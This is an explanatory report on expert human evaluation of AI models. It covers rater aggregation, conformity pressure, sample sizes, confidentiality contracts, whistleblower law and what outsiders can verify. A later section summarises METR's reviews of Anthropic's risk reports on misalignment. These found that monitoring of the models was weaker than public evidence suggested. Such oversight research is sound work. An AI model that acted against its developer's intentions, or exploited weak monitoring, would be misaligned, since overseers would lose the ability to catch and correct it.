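### Averaging, voting and adjudication

Suppose five physicians score a reply about chest pain, and four give it 5, 5, 5 and 4. The fifth gives it 1 after noticing that it tells the patient to wait until morning before calling anyone.

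The average is 4, which looks like the score of a good reply with small faults. Averaging works well when differences are random, because generous and harsh errors tend to cancel out, but here it hides the one observation that matters. Jafari and colleagues make a related objection, that an average of scores based on different clinical approaches may not represent any psychiatrist's actual judgement.

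A majority vote would pass the reply by four to one. Voting limits the damage a careless rater can do, but it also limits the influence of a rater who is the only careful one. It also makes individual raters look better than they are if their own votes count towards the majority they are compared with. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this by measuring how well each of three senior physicians grades against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding whenever those two disagree.

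Adjudication gives the fifth physician a chance to point out the dangerous sentence, and its outcome can differ a great deal from a vote. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three readers discussed 152 administrative texts after splitting over whether each one described research. Their final decision matched the original majority in only 99 cases, and in 46 of the other 53 the group changed the verdict to "research". The final decisions matched one reader's initial labels 109 times and another's only 57 times. The first reader may have been right more often or argued better, and the counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

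Many organisers let one senior reviewer decide, which is quick and usually consistent, but the result then depends on who the reviewer is. When two medical experts reviewed the same disputed section in Cecil and Freedman's study, they disagreed 19% of the time. Reviewers who saw earlier comments sometimes changed their minds, which helps if the comment is right but does harm if it is persuasive and wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) instead pooled several physicians' ratings to depend less on any one of them.

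The organiser can also keep all five scores. Anyone who sees 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 will want to know why one expert gave a 1. The developer can then also report results separately for replies on which experts agreed and replies on which they didn't, as Borgohain and Mariathas recommend. Keeping every score is of little use with very few raters, though. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases had exactly two raters, so nearly every disagreement was a tie.

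In a pre-release evaluation, it seems sensible to average scores for general quality but send every report of a dangerous error to an adjudicator, however many raters missed it. The organiser should keep the original scores in both cases.

### Pressure to agree

Discussion between raters can correct mistakes, but it can also make people give in. A GlobalLogic worker who had rated answers for Gemini and Google's AI search summaries described this in a Guardian report that Casilli reproduces. She said that after raters submitted their scores, others received the same cases, and those who differed held "consensus meetings". In practice, she said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answers.

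The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees but attributes this claim only to her, and she was anonymous. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Her account is good evidence that such meetings happened on her projects, but weak evidence of how often they involved bullying. Casilli, a sociologist quoted by the Guardian, said collaboration can improve accuracy, but people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

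These meetings can distort an agreement figure even when no rater bullies another. Suppose two raters independently agree on 70 replies out of 100 and then settle the other 30 in meetings. If the vendor calculates agreement from the final scores, it can report 100%. The developer may then think the two experts reached every verdict independently, when for 30 replies one of them changed a score. Raters who dislike the meetings may also start to guess what their colleague will say, which would inflate agreement even in the first scores.

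Raters who see the same suggestion may agree more even if they never meet. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling videos with AI suggestions agreed more than people without them (0.67 compared with 0.62 on a measure of agreement), but their labels were no closer to the group's consensus. The suggestions may have removed trivial differences over where a scene began, or drawn everyone towards the AI's opinion.

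*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) reports a larger gap. Raters who met weekly to discuss examples had agreement scores 0.248 higher on average than crowd workers who never talked to each other. The raters said the meetings helped them understand the task, which may explain much of the gain. But the two groups were different people, and discussion also teaches raters which answers their colleagues expect.

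An organiser can keep the benefits of discussion by having raters lock in their first scores before they talk. The readers in *Counting Under Disagreement* did this, and the published agreement figures use only their first labels. A vendor could also record who changed each score and why, which would show whether one rater nearly always gives way to another.

### How many raters

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much an average improves as raters are added. It starts from the reliability of a single rater, r, as measured by an intraclass correlation. For k raters:

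reliability of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, three raters together have 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67, and five have 2.0 ÷ 2.6 = 0.77. The first two extra raters add 0.27, and the next two add only 0.10. Starting at 0.40 is realistic, since the rough calculation for HealthBench implies about 0.39. For the psychiatrists in Jafari's study, reliability was 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for all three. Reaching 0.80 would require 11 such psychiatrists.

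The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. Adding raters reduces random error, because one person's lapse of attention seldom coincides with another's, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the raters share. If all five physicians prefer long replies, their average rating will favour long replies as much as each physician does.

### How many tasks

A reliable score for each task doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison between two models, because the next set of tasks might favour the other one. Suppose a new checkpoint beats the old one on 55% of 220 independent tasks, with one rating per task and no ties. The usual 95% margin of error is:

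margin = 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 220) = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points

The true win rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 62%. That range includes 50%, so the result doesn't show that the new checkpoint is better. The developer would need about 780 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

More ratings of the same 220 tasks would help, but new tasks would help more. The table assumes that two raters' verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.40:

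| Tasks | Ratings per task | Total ratings | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 220 | 6.6 |
| 220 | 3 | 660 | 5.1 |
| 220 | 5 | 1,100 | 4.7 |
| 660 | 1 | 660 | 3.8 |
| 1,100 | 1 | 1,100 | 2.9 |

GDPval's design produces 1,980 comparisons per model from 220 tasks. With 220 tasks, the margin of error cannot fall below about 4.2 points, however many raters grade them. Treating the 1,980 comparisons as independent would give a margin of 2.2 points and make a 55% win rate seem conclusive.

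*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators to simulate repeated comparisons of translation systems. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Pairs of raters often ranked the systems differently on a single document, but their rankings were much more similar across all the documents they shared. For English-to-Chinese translation, the correlation between their rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.85.

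Riley and colleagues also recommend that the same person rate every system's version of a document, so that a strict rater doesn't penalise only one system, and that raters share the work equally. Comparing two models on the same tasks helps for a similar reason. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this paired comparison can detect smaller differences than separate tests, because neither model gets easier tasks.

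The new tasks have to be independent of each other. Ten questions about one patient's record may all depend on the same misread blood test, so they provide much less information than ten questions about ten patients. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error.

The same problem arises when a few people rate everything. If three lawyers rate 1,000 contracts, their shared taste affects all 1,000 results. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between models using existing ratings. In one simulation with 5,000 ratings of the DICES conversations, ignoring that the same people had rated many conversations lowered the p-value from 0.045 to 0.019. A lower p-value makes a difference look less like chance, so the result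 seemed more certain than it was.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise developers to add tasks if they want to know the majority verdict, and to add raters per task if they want to know how opinion is divided, which often takes more than ten raters for each task. Their simulations used ratings, mostly by non-specialists, of subjective matters such as whether a comment is offensive.

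Several raters are also necessary when a single reply matters on its own. Overlooking an overdose in one reply may barely change a win rate over 1,000 tasks, but it could kill a patient. If each physician independently has a one-in-five chance of noticing the overdose, as the first-round raters did in Cecil and Freedman's study, three physicians will all miss it about half the time.

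## What confidentiality terms forbid, and what the law still allows

A physician who notices an overdose in an unreleased model's reply can report it to the project, but usually can't tell anyone else. Her contract makes the reply, her rating of it and often the developer's name confidential. The law overrides parts of such contracts, but it gives freelance raters less protection than employees.

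### The contracts OpenAI published

In November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations, such as METR, that test its models before release. The excerpts don't show what a vendor asks an individual rater to sign. They use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one contract, and an assessor may have agreed to some of these terms but not others.

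The first excerpt lets assessors use their work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication. Confidential information includes "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it to the general public by the proposed publication date.

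The secrecy can continue after launch, because the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models, and the public never gets most checkpoints. If the released GPT-5 differed from the July versions that SecureBio tested, findings about those versions would stay confidential unless OpenAI approved them. SecureBio could repeat its tests on the public model, but they would not reveal a problem that OpenAI had fixed in the meantime.

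The second excerpt is broader and covers anything the assessor learns on the job about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research, along with the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester who writes a rubric during the project therefore can't share it with colleagues elsewhere, or publish the clause that prevents this. The excerpt exempts information that is already public, that the assessor can show it already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. These exemptions should cover an assessor's existing test questions, but not the results of putting them to an OpenAI model.

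Under the third excerpt, the duty ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they qualify. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A list of mistakes made by a 2025 checkpoint will probably have little commercial value by 2027, but OpenAI could argue that a rubric it still uses remains valuable. The excerpt's publication terms are also looser, since researchers can publish noncommercial work on a generally available version without written approval.

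The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to answer a request to publish and don't limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. So assessors can get approval, but outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI refuses or what it asks assessors to remove.

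The third excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That would cover a response to a subpoena. Nothing in the excerpts would cover an assessor who volunteers a concern to a regulator, although the full contracts may.

### Developers' publication rules

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers' arrangements for outside testing in November 2025. Much of its information came from the companies' answers to a survey. The rules apply to organisations that test for serious risks, and again not to individual raters:

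| Developer | Publishing findings from tests before release | Longest access reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction | Not given |
| OpenAI | After company review and possible redaction, with prior approval | 2–3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | No rule given | 3–5 weeks |
| xAI | After company review and possible redaction | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai | No company approval needed once the model is out | Not given |
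| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No information | No information |

OpenAI told the institute that assessors don't need approval to publish tests they run independently on a released model. For its own system cards, OpenAI lets assessors check the facts in its summary of their findings, but has the final say on what to include. Google DeepMind lets outside testers choose their methods, but its own staff write the reports from the testers' data and analyses. It doesn't name the testers, so readers who doubt a result can't check it with anyone outside the company.

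Z.ai's rule looks the most permissive. But the one assessor the company named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is subordinate to a Chinese government ministry, so it may need the government's permission as well as the company's.

Some of these rules may have changed since. OpenAI presumably approved SecureBio's November 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, including its criticism of an early variant. This suggests OpenAI sometimes lets assessors publish unflattering results about a checkpoint it never released, at least after fixing the problem.

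### What individual raters agree to

Vendors publish some of their rules for raters. Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* let its contractors describe their work in general terms and review Mercor itself on sites such as Glassdoor. They can't name a client, post screenshots or completed tasks, or repeat questions that other people asked in the project. Contractors sign a separate confidentiality agreement, which also assigns their inventions. Mercor lets them read it before signing but won't change individual clauses, because it wants the same terms for everyone.

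Handshake, a careers network that also supplies experts to AI developers, gives those experts a sample CV entry. The entry mentions writing prompts to assess language models and checking the answers for scientific accuracy, but Handshake tells people to leave out the AI lab's name. This can hide a conflict of interest. A pharmacist might rate one developer's model in the evenings while also advising a hospital on which model to buy. The hospital would have no way to know that the two jobs overlap, and neither would the pharmacist if nobody had told her the client's name.

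Outlier's *Community Guidelines* are stricter. They apply to all platforms of Outlier's parent company, Scale AI, and forbid contributors to reveal who the customers are or to discuss projects outside approved channels. Contributors can't share instructions or screenshots, even with each other. They also can't print project material, email it to themselves or keep their own records of it. An earlier version, from 2023, had nearly the same prohibitions.

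After a project ends, a rater who has obeyed the ban on keeping records has only her memory of what the model wrote and how she scored it. Unlike a duty of silence alone, the ban may leave her with no evidence to support a report of a problem, even if the law lets her make one. The guidelines do not mention an exception for reports to officials, though Outlier's separate terms of use might.

### From developer to vendor to rater

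A rater's duty of confidentiality usually starts in a contract between the AI company and a vendor, which the rater never sees. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) sets general terms for its suppliers, including vendors of crowd work. Under these terms, everything a vendor delivers becomes Anthropic's property and its confidential information. The vendor can share confidential information only with people who need it and are legally bound to protect it, and must impose the same restrictions on them. Google's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) has almost identical wording. The vendor then writes its own agreement with the rater. If a staffing agency is also involved, as at GlobalLogic, the restrictions must also pass through a contract with the agency.

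Vendors have a strong financial reason to be strict with raters about confidentiality. Anthropic generally limits each side's liability to the total value of the contract, but removes the limit for breaches of confidentiality. It can also end the contract immediately if such a breach occurs. A screenshot leaked by one rater could therefore cost a vendor more than it earned from the whole project.

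The need-to-know rule also helps explain why Katya, the Mercor rater, never learned whose model she was working on. A physician can check a dose without knowing which company built the model. Withholding the company's name also helps keep the grading blind.

Hiding what the ratings are for is harder to justify, but the vendor may not know either. The developer owns the ratings, so it can use them to test a checkpoint, train the next one, or both. Handshake says that AI labs design the tasks, and it lists evaluating responses and trying to stump the model alongside giving feedback that helps models improve. An expert who wants to help test models but not train them has no obvious way to make that choice.

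This secrecy can make a rater's other obligations impossible to follow. A published version of Mercor's *Terms of service* bars workers from working for any client that Mercor introduces, directly or indirectly, until two years after they leave, unless Mercor agrees. A rater who knows her employer's customer only as "the client" can't tell which companies she has to avoid.

### Why developers want secrecy

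Some secrecy makes evaluation more reliable. If test questions and rubrics reach the web, developers may train a later model on them, and it may score better without having improved. The developer of the model being tested could cause the same problem, because it can see every question an assessor sends to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic runs outside evaluations with settings that prevent it from storing the content, and OpenAI offers this on request where it is technically feasible. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they neither log nor keep the exchanges, although Google DeepMind's testers share some of them by agreement. In the EU, developers that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to store or analyse such tests without the evaluators' permission.

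If a biologist finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, publishing it would help others get the same explanation. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI developers, similarly says that a detailed description of how safeguards work could help people defeat them. These risks are a reason to withhold the details, but not the result. OpenAI, for example, published how many of its biology red teamers' submissions exceeded its risk thresholds, but not the prompts.

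Raters may also see private messages. OpenAI's Project Lily had contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. The users are not parties to the rater's contract, so they depend on the companies to keep the rater from disclosing their messages.

Developers have commercial reasons too. A rival that learned how a checkpoint performs could guess its release date and plan how to criticize it. Good rubrics are expensive to write, and a competitor could copy a leaked one for free. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

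The reasons for confidentiality last for different lengths of time. Information about a checkpoint's performance loses most of its commercial value once a better model is out, while a user's medical history stays private permanently. A confidentiality duty with no end date treats both the same.

### The Mercor breach

A theft from Mercor in March 2026 suggests how much developers value this material. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which draws on Wired's reporting, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that companies use to connect their programs to AI services. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes on 27 March. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

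The stolen data came to about four terabytes, according to court filings and the hackers. Roughly three-quarters of it was recorded interviews and identity documents, and the rest was a user database and Mercor's source code. It may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor worked for several developers at once, and they worried that the thieves might also have obtained their criteria for selecting data, their instructions for labelling it and their training strategies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that this happened.

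Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment. Meta didn't explain why it was willing to disrupt work it was paying for. It may consider the material extremely valuable, or it may simply have stopped trusting Mercor's security. OpenAI's decision suggests that the possible loss was not bad enough to justify stopping. The reported concern was mainly about training, although a training rubric can look exactly like an evaluation rubric.

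None of this required a rater to break a confidentiality agreement, and the people who had signed those agreements were among the main victims. Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor within weeks.

### Talking about pay and working conditions

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They can discuss pay, hours and workloads with each other, and generally with a union or a journalist. An employer can't use a confidentiality agreement to take that right away, but can still use one to protect real business secrets. A rater who is free to complain about her deadlines therefore can't necessarily publish the model's answers.

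Even so, complaints about working conditions can reveal a lot about the quality of an evaluation. GlobalLogic's raters complained about short deadlines and the rule against skipping unfamiliar questions, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt the ratings.

*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union filed a legal complaint about GlobalLogic over this right on 18 February 2025. The union filed it with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the act. The union said the company managed about 1,800 employees who rated, labelled or helped train Google's AI products. One of them, the super rater Ricardo Levario, had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. The union alleged that GlobalLogic then banned discussion of wages in its online social channels while allowing other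 topics unrelated to work, and fired Levario for breaking the new rule.

The union also shared a recording in which a manager encouraged employees to post memes and said that pay and benefits were better discussed one to one. If the recording is representative, it supports the claim about the ban, because the law is meant to prevent employers from singling out pay. It is weaker evidence of why the company fired Levario. He also said he was fired after making a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

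The case page, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), still listed the case as open in December 2025, and no ruling appears to be public. The NLRB opened another case on 30 May 2025 over an alleged unlawful dismissal. If the union wins, the board can order GlobalLogic to change its policy and reinstate Levario with back pay, but it can't impose punitive damages. Google told Eidelson that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for the workers' conditions. The board had earlier ruled that Alphabet, Google's parent, was also an employer of some other contract staff, and Alphabet was challenging that ruling in court.

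The rules may become less favourable to workers. The board's 2023 *Stericycle* decision made it easier to challenge a workplace rule that could discourage employees from using their rights, even if the rule doesn't mention those rights. A broad confidentiality policy could easily be such a rule. But the board now has a Republican majority and enough members to decide cases again, and OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that it may reconsider several precedents. *Stericycle* could be among them.

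### Employees and contractors

The act does not protect independent contractors. GlobalLogic's raters could bring a case because the company or its agencies employed them. That may be partly because Google requires suppliers to use employees for its work unless a particular contract allows otherwise. Mercor, by contrast, says all contracts on its platform are independent contractor arrangements. If an employee and a contractor, both physicians, rated the same answers for the same developer, only the employee would have a federal right to compare pay with her colleagues.

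The NLRB decides whether a worker is an employee by looking at the actual working relationship, including how much control the company has, and not just at the label in the contract. Mercor fixes pay rates, caps weekly hours and requires time-tracking software, all of which might suggest employment. But it also lets most people choose when they work, which suggests the opposite. A contractor who spoke out, relying on the argument that she was an employee, would learn only afterwards whether the law protected her.

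She would also have little job security in the meantime. Mercor tells contractors that a project team's decision to remove someone is final and that its support staff can't reverse it. A rater who is removed after making a complaint may never learn whether the complaint played a part.

### Confidential reports to officials

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects contractors as well as employees. A person can't be held liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, or for revealing one in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit. Agreements with individual employees and contractors have to mention this immunity. A company that leaves the notice out can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or its legal fees from the employee or contractor under the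 act.

If the physician who saw the overdose suspects that the developer is advertising the model as safe for calculating doses while knowing that it isn't, she might reasonably suspect illegal deception of consumers. She could then take the evidence in confidence to the Federal Trade Commission, or ask a lawyer whether she is right. If she merely thinks the model isn't ready, she has no suspected violation to report. She loses the immunity if she gives the same evidence to a newspaper.

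Another gap in the immunity is that it applies to claims under trade-secret law but does not expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that would stop people from reporting crimes, but a rater who earns $45 an hour may not want to pay a lawyer to find out whether her contract is enforceable. Securities law is clearer. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation. This could help a rater, whether an employee or a contractor, who believes that a developer lied to investors about its test results.

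### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most compute-intensive AI models from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting problems, and from punishing those who do. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

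Few raters will benefit, because the law protects only the developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a vendor's contractor, or a physician on the developer's own staff who only checks the quality of medical answers. A catastrophic risk also has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A model that gives individual patients bad doses wouldn't meet that definition, even if it eventually harmed hundreds of them.

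SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. California's general whistleblower law protects a vendor's employees when they report suspected violations to the government, whether or not the report concerns a catastrophic risk, but it too covers only employees.

### The European directive and the US bills

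The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, self-employed people, and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so a freelance rater hired through several subcontractors can qualify. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, public health, consumer protection and data protection. A person who reasonably believes a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and no contract can waive this protection.

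Under the EU's whistleblower directive, raters can report breaches inside the company or directly to an authority. They can go public only in narrower circumstances, for example if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act from August 2026, and the European Commission opened a channel for reporting them in November 2025.

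The directive is still poorly suited to many concerns about unreleased models. It protects reports of unlawful conduct, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. A rater in Spain who finds that a checkpoint gives dangerous advice may therefore have found a problem with the model but not a breach of the law. Her position would be stronger if the developer then released the model and misreported the test to regulators, though she would also need to know who the developer was.

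The main US federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The physician's overdose would be much more likely to meet that standard than California's, and she couldn't sign the protection away. The bill does not appear to have become law.

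## What outsiders cannot check, and what could be disclosed

When a rater reports a concern to a regulator in confidence, only the regulator learns of it. A hospital choosing a model, or a scientist who doubts a result, still has to judge an expert evaluation from what the developer publishes. Leaks fill a few gaps, as they did for OpenAI's Project Lily, but outsiders cannot rely on a leak about the particular evaluation they need to judge.

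### Nine things a reader needs

To assess an expert evaluation, a reader needs to know who the raters were, how the organiser chose them, what instructions they received, which prompts the model answered, and which checkpoint produced the answers. The reader also needs the individual ratings, the agreement between raters, a list of any raters or ratings the organiser excluded, and the terms of payment.

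For example, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, has about two pages on an exercise in which experts probed, before the release, how much the model would add to a person's ability to do dangerous biological work. An online summary of the card, *Section 2*, condenses those pages into one table entry: more than 12 experts took part, the median uplift was 2 out of 4, and the model was a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time but doesn't consistently produce novel insights. Many people who hear of such a result will learn about this much. The marks below are for that entry, and the full card has room for more detail.

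| What a reader needs | In the summary entry | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Partly given: more than 12 experts | Experts in a neighbouring field |
| How they were chosen | Missing | A preference for people who had been easy to work with |
| Instructions | Partly given: a scale with a top score of 4 | A question about helping experts, when the worry is novices |
| Prompts | Missing | Tasks on which the model was bound to look weak, or strong |
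| Checkpoint | Partly given: the model's name | Ratings of a version that nobody released |
| Individual ratings | Partly given: the median | A minority who saw serious danger |
| Agreement | Missing | Experts who understood the scale differently |
| Exclusions | Missing | The removal of inconvenient raters |
| Payment | Missing | A reason to hurry, or to please the client |

The median alone doesn't show how many experts gave high scores. If seven of 13 experts gave the model a 2 and the other six gave it the maximum score of 4, the median would still be 2. For a question about weapons, those six scores would matter more than the median.

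Excluding raters can change an average just as easily. Suppose eight of ten experts give a model 4 and two give it 1, for an average of 3.4. If the organiser drops those two as careless, the average becomes 4. The organiser may be right, but a reader who sees only the 4 doesn't know that anyone was dropped and so can't question the decision.

OpenAI disclosed more in its card for ChatGPT agent than this entry contains. It gave the hours that each of its seven biology experts spent and the scale they used, and it said that they worked with a version trained not to refuse.

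These details matter because some release decisions depend heavily on expert judgement. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the highly specialised expertise needed to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Most of that conclusion depended on experts and non-experts judging the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance to be inadequate. Nobody can rerun a conversation that an unnamed virologist had with a model in August, as an outsider could rerun an automated test with access to the model and the questions.

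### Results that never appear

All nine items concern an evaluation that the developer has published. A reader also needs to know about the ones it hasn't.

Suppose a new checkpoint is exactly as good as the old one, and the developer compares them in five separate evaluations, each with 220 different tasks and one rating per task. The true win rate is 50%, but by chance the highest of the five results will be about 54% on average. A developer that publishes only the highest result misleads its readers, even though the result is genuine. This can happen without bad faith, because staff who expect an improvement will look harder for faults in the four disappointing evaluations and will probably find some.

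A developer could deal with the suspicion by publishing a dated list of its planned evaluations before the raters start. The list would reveal little beyond the fact that a model was coming.

### Checkpoints that differ or disappear

SecureBio's figures for GPT-5 came from two July versions of the model, which OpenAI released in August. The figures were at least labelled with dates. Without a label, a reader will assume that the ratings describe the released product.

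Safeguards can cause a mismatch even when the underlying model is the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. If a biologist rated "the model" low for usefulness, readers would need to know which configuration the biologist used, because a low score for Fable 5.1 could reflect a working safeguard rather than a lack of knowledge.

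If raters evaluate a checkpoint that differs from the released model, their ratings can make the released model look better or worse than it is. Physicians might approve of a checkpoint's frank answers, and the developer might then make the model more cautious in the last week before launch. Or they might report a dangerous behavior that training removes in that same week.

If the rated version of a model is gone, nobody can settle a dispute about its ratings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* for stable access, meaning that outsiders can keep using a version after newer ones replace it. They point out that independent replication depends on stable access, which also makes it harder for developers to pick out their best runs. Storing an old checkpoint costs little, but keeping it running for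 outside testers takes hardware and staff that a developer would rather use for the next model.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Secrecy can also keep information from the experts themselves. The case of the mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath is unusually well documented, though it is only a parallel because they wrote problems for AI systems and did not rate outputs.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that formed the core of the benchmark. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the benchmark's announcement in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December.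 Epoch then named OpenAI as a supporter but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

Many contributors did not know about this. They had been told to keep the problems confidential, and could reasonably have assumed that this meant confidential from AI companies. Some might have declined to take part had they known that a developer could test its models on their work at any time.

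The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI disclosed so little. Epoch AI acknowledges that the agreement allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically. Its staff told some mathematicians about the funding but not others, and never named the company. The confidentiality clause seems to have made people more cautious than its wording required, and the same probably happens with vendors and raters.

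Readers of o3's score on the benchmark also lacked information about how OpenAI could use the problems. Epoch's staff later said that OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. Even a developer that kept such a promise could use the problems to compare checkpoints and keep whatever changes raised the score.

Epoch AI has since committed to telling all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publishing this information. It can still test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

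### What METR saw in Anthropic's report

Outsiders seldom find out whether withheld evidence would have changed their minds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is a partial exception. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The three reviewers, who work for METR, read Anthropic's internal report, which includes material missing from the public version, *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026).

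Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, though mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Nobody in this case was scoring replies with a rubric, but the reviewers could compare the public and confidential evidence, and the confidential evidence looked worse. Someone who read only the public report, however carefully, would have overrated the monitoring. Readers now know that the public evidence was too favorable, but they still can't see the confidential examples, so they can't tell whether the reviewers gave them too much weight or too little. This is only one case, and withheld evidence may well be reassuring in others.

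Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made only minor changes after the company's feedback and kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review but less so about the arrangement, because outsiders might never have known the review existed if Anthropic had vetoed it.

The terms of such reviews have varied. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but by November METR had won the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing.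 With greater access, the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### When nothing is secret

Academic research suggests that outsiders may not be able to check expert evaluations even if developers released their files. Checking is also difficult in universities, where most human evaluations of language software involve no trade secrets and the researchers want others to read about them.

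*Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for published human evaluations that several laboratories could repeat together. Only 13% of the papers considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even counting what the original researchers supplied on request. The team then selected experiments from this group and found flaws in all but one that made it doubtful whether repeating them would be meaningful. It had to abandon its original plan, and instead planned to standardise each experiment and then have it repeated twice.

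In a second paper from the same year, *Non-repeatable experiments and non-reproducible results*, Belz, Thomson, Reiter and Mille estimated that outsiders could repeat 5% of human evaluations from public information alone. Help from the original researchers raised the figure to about 20%. When others repeated an evaluation, both the scores and the conclusions often differed from the original.

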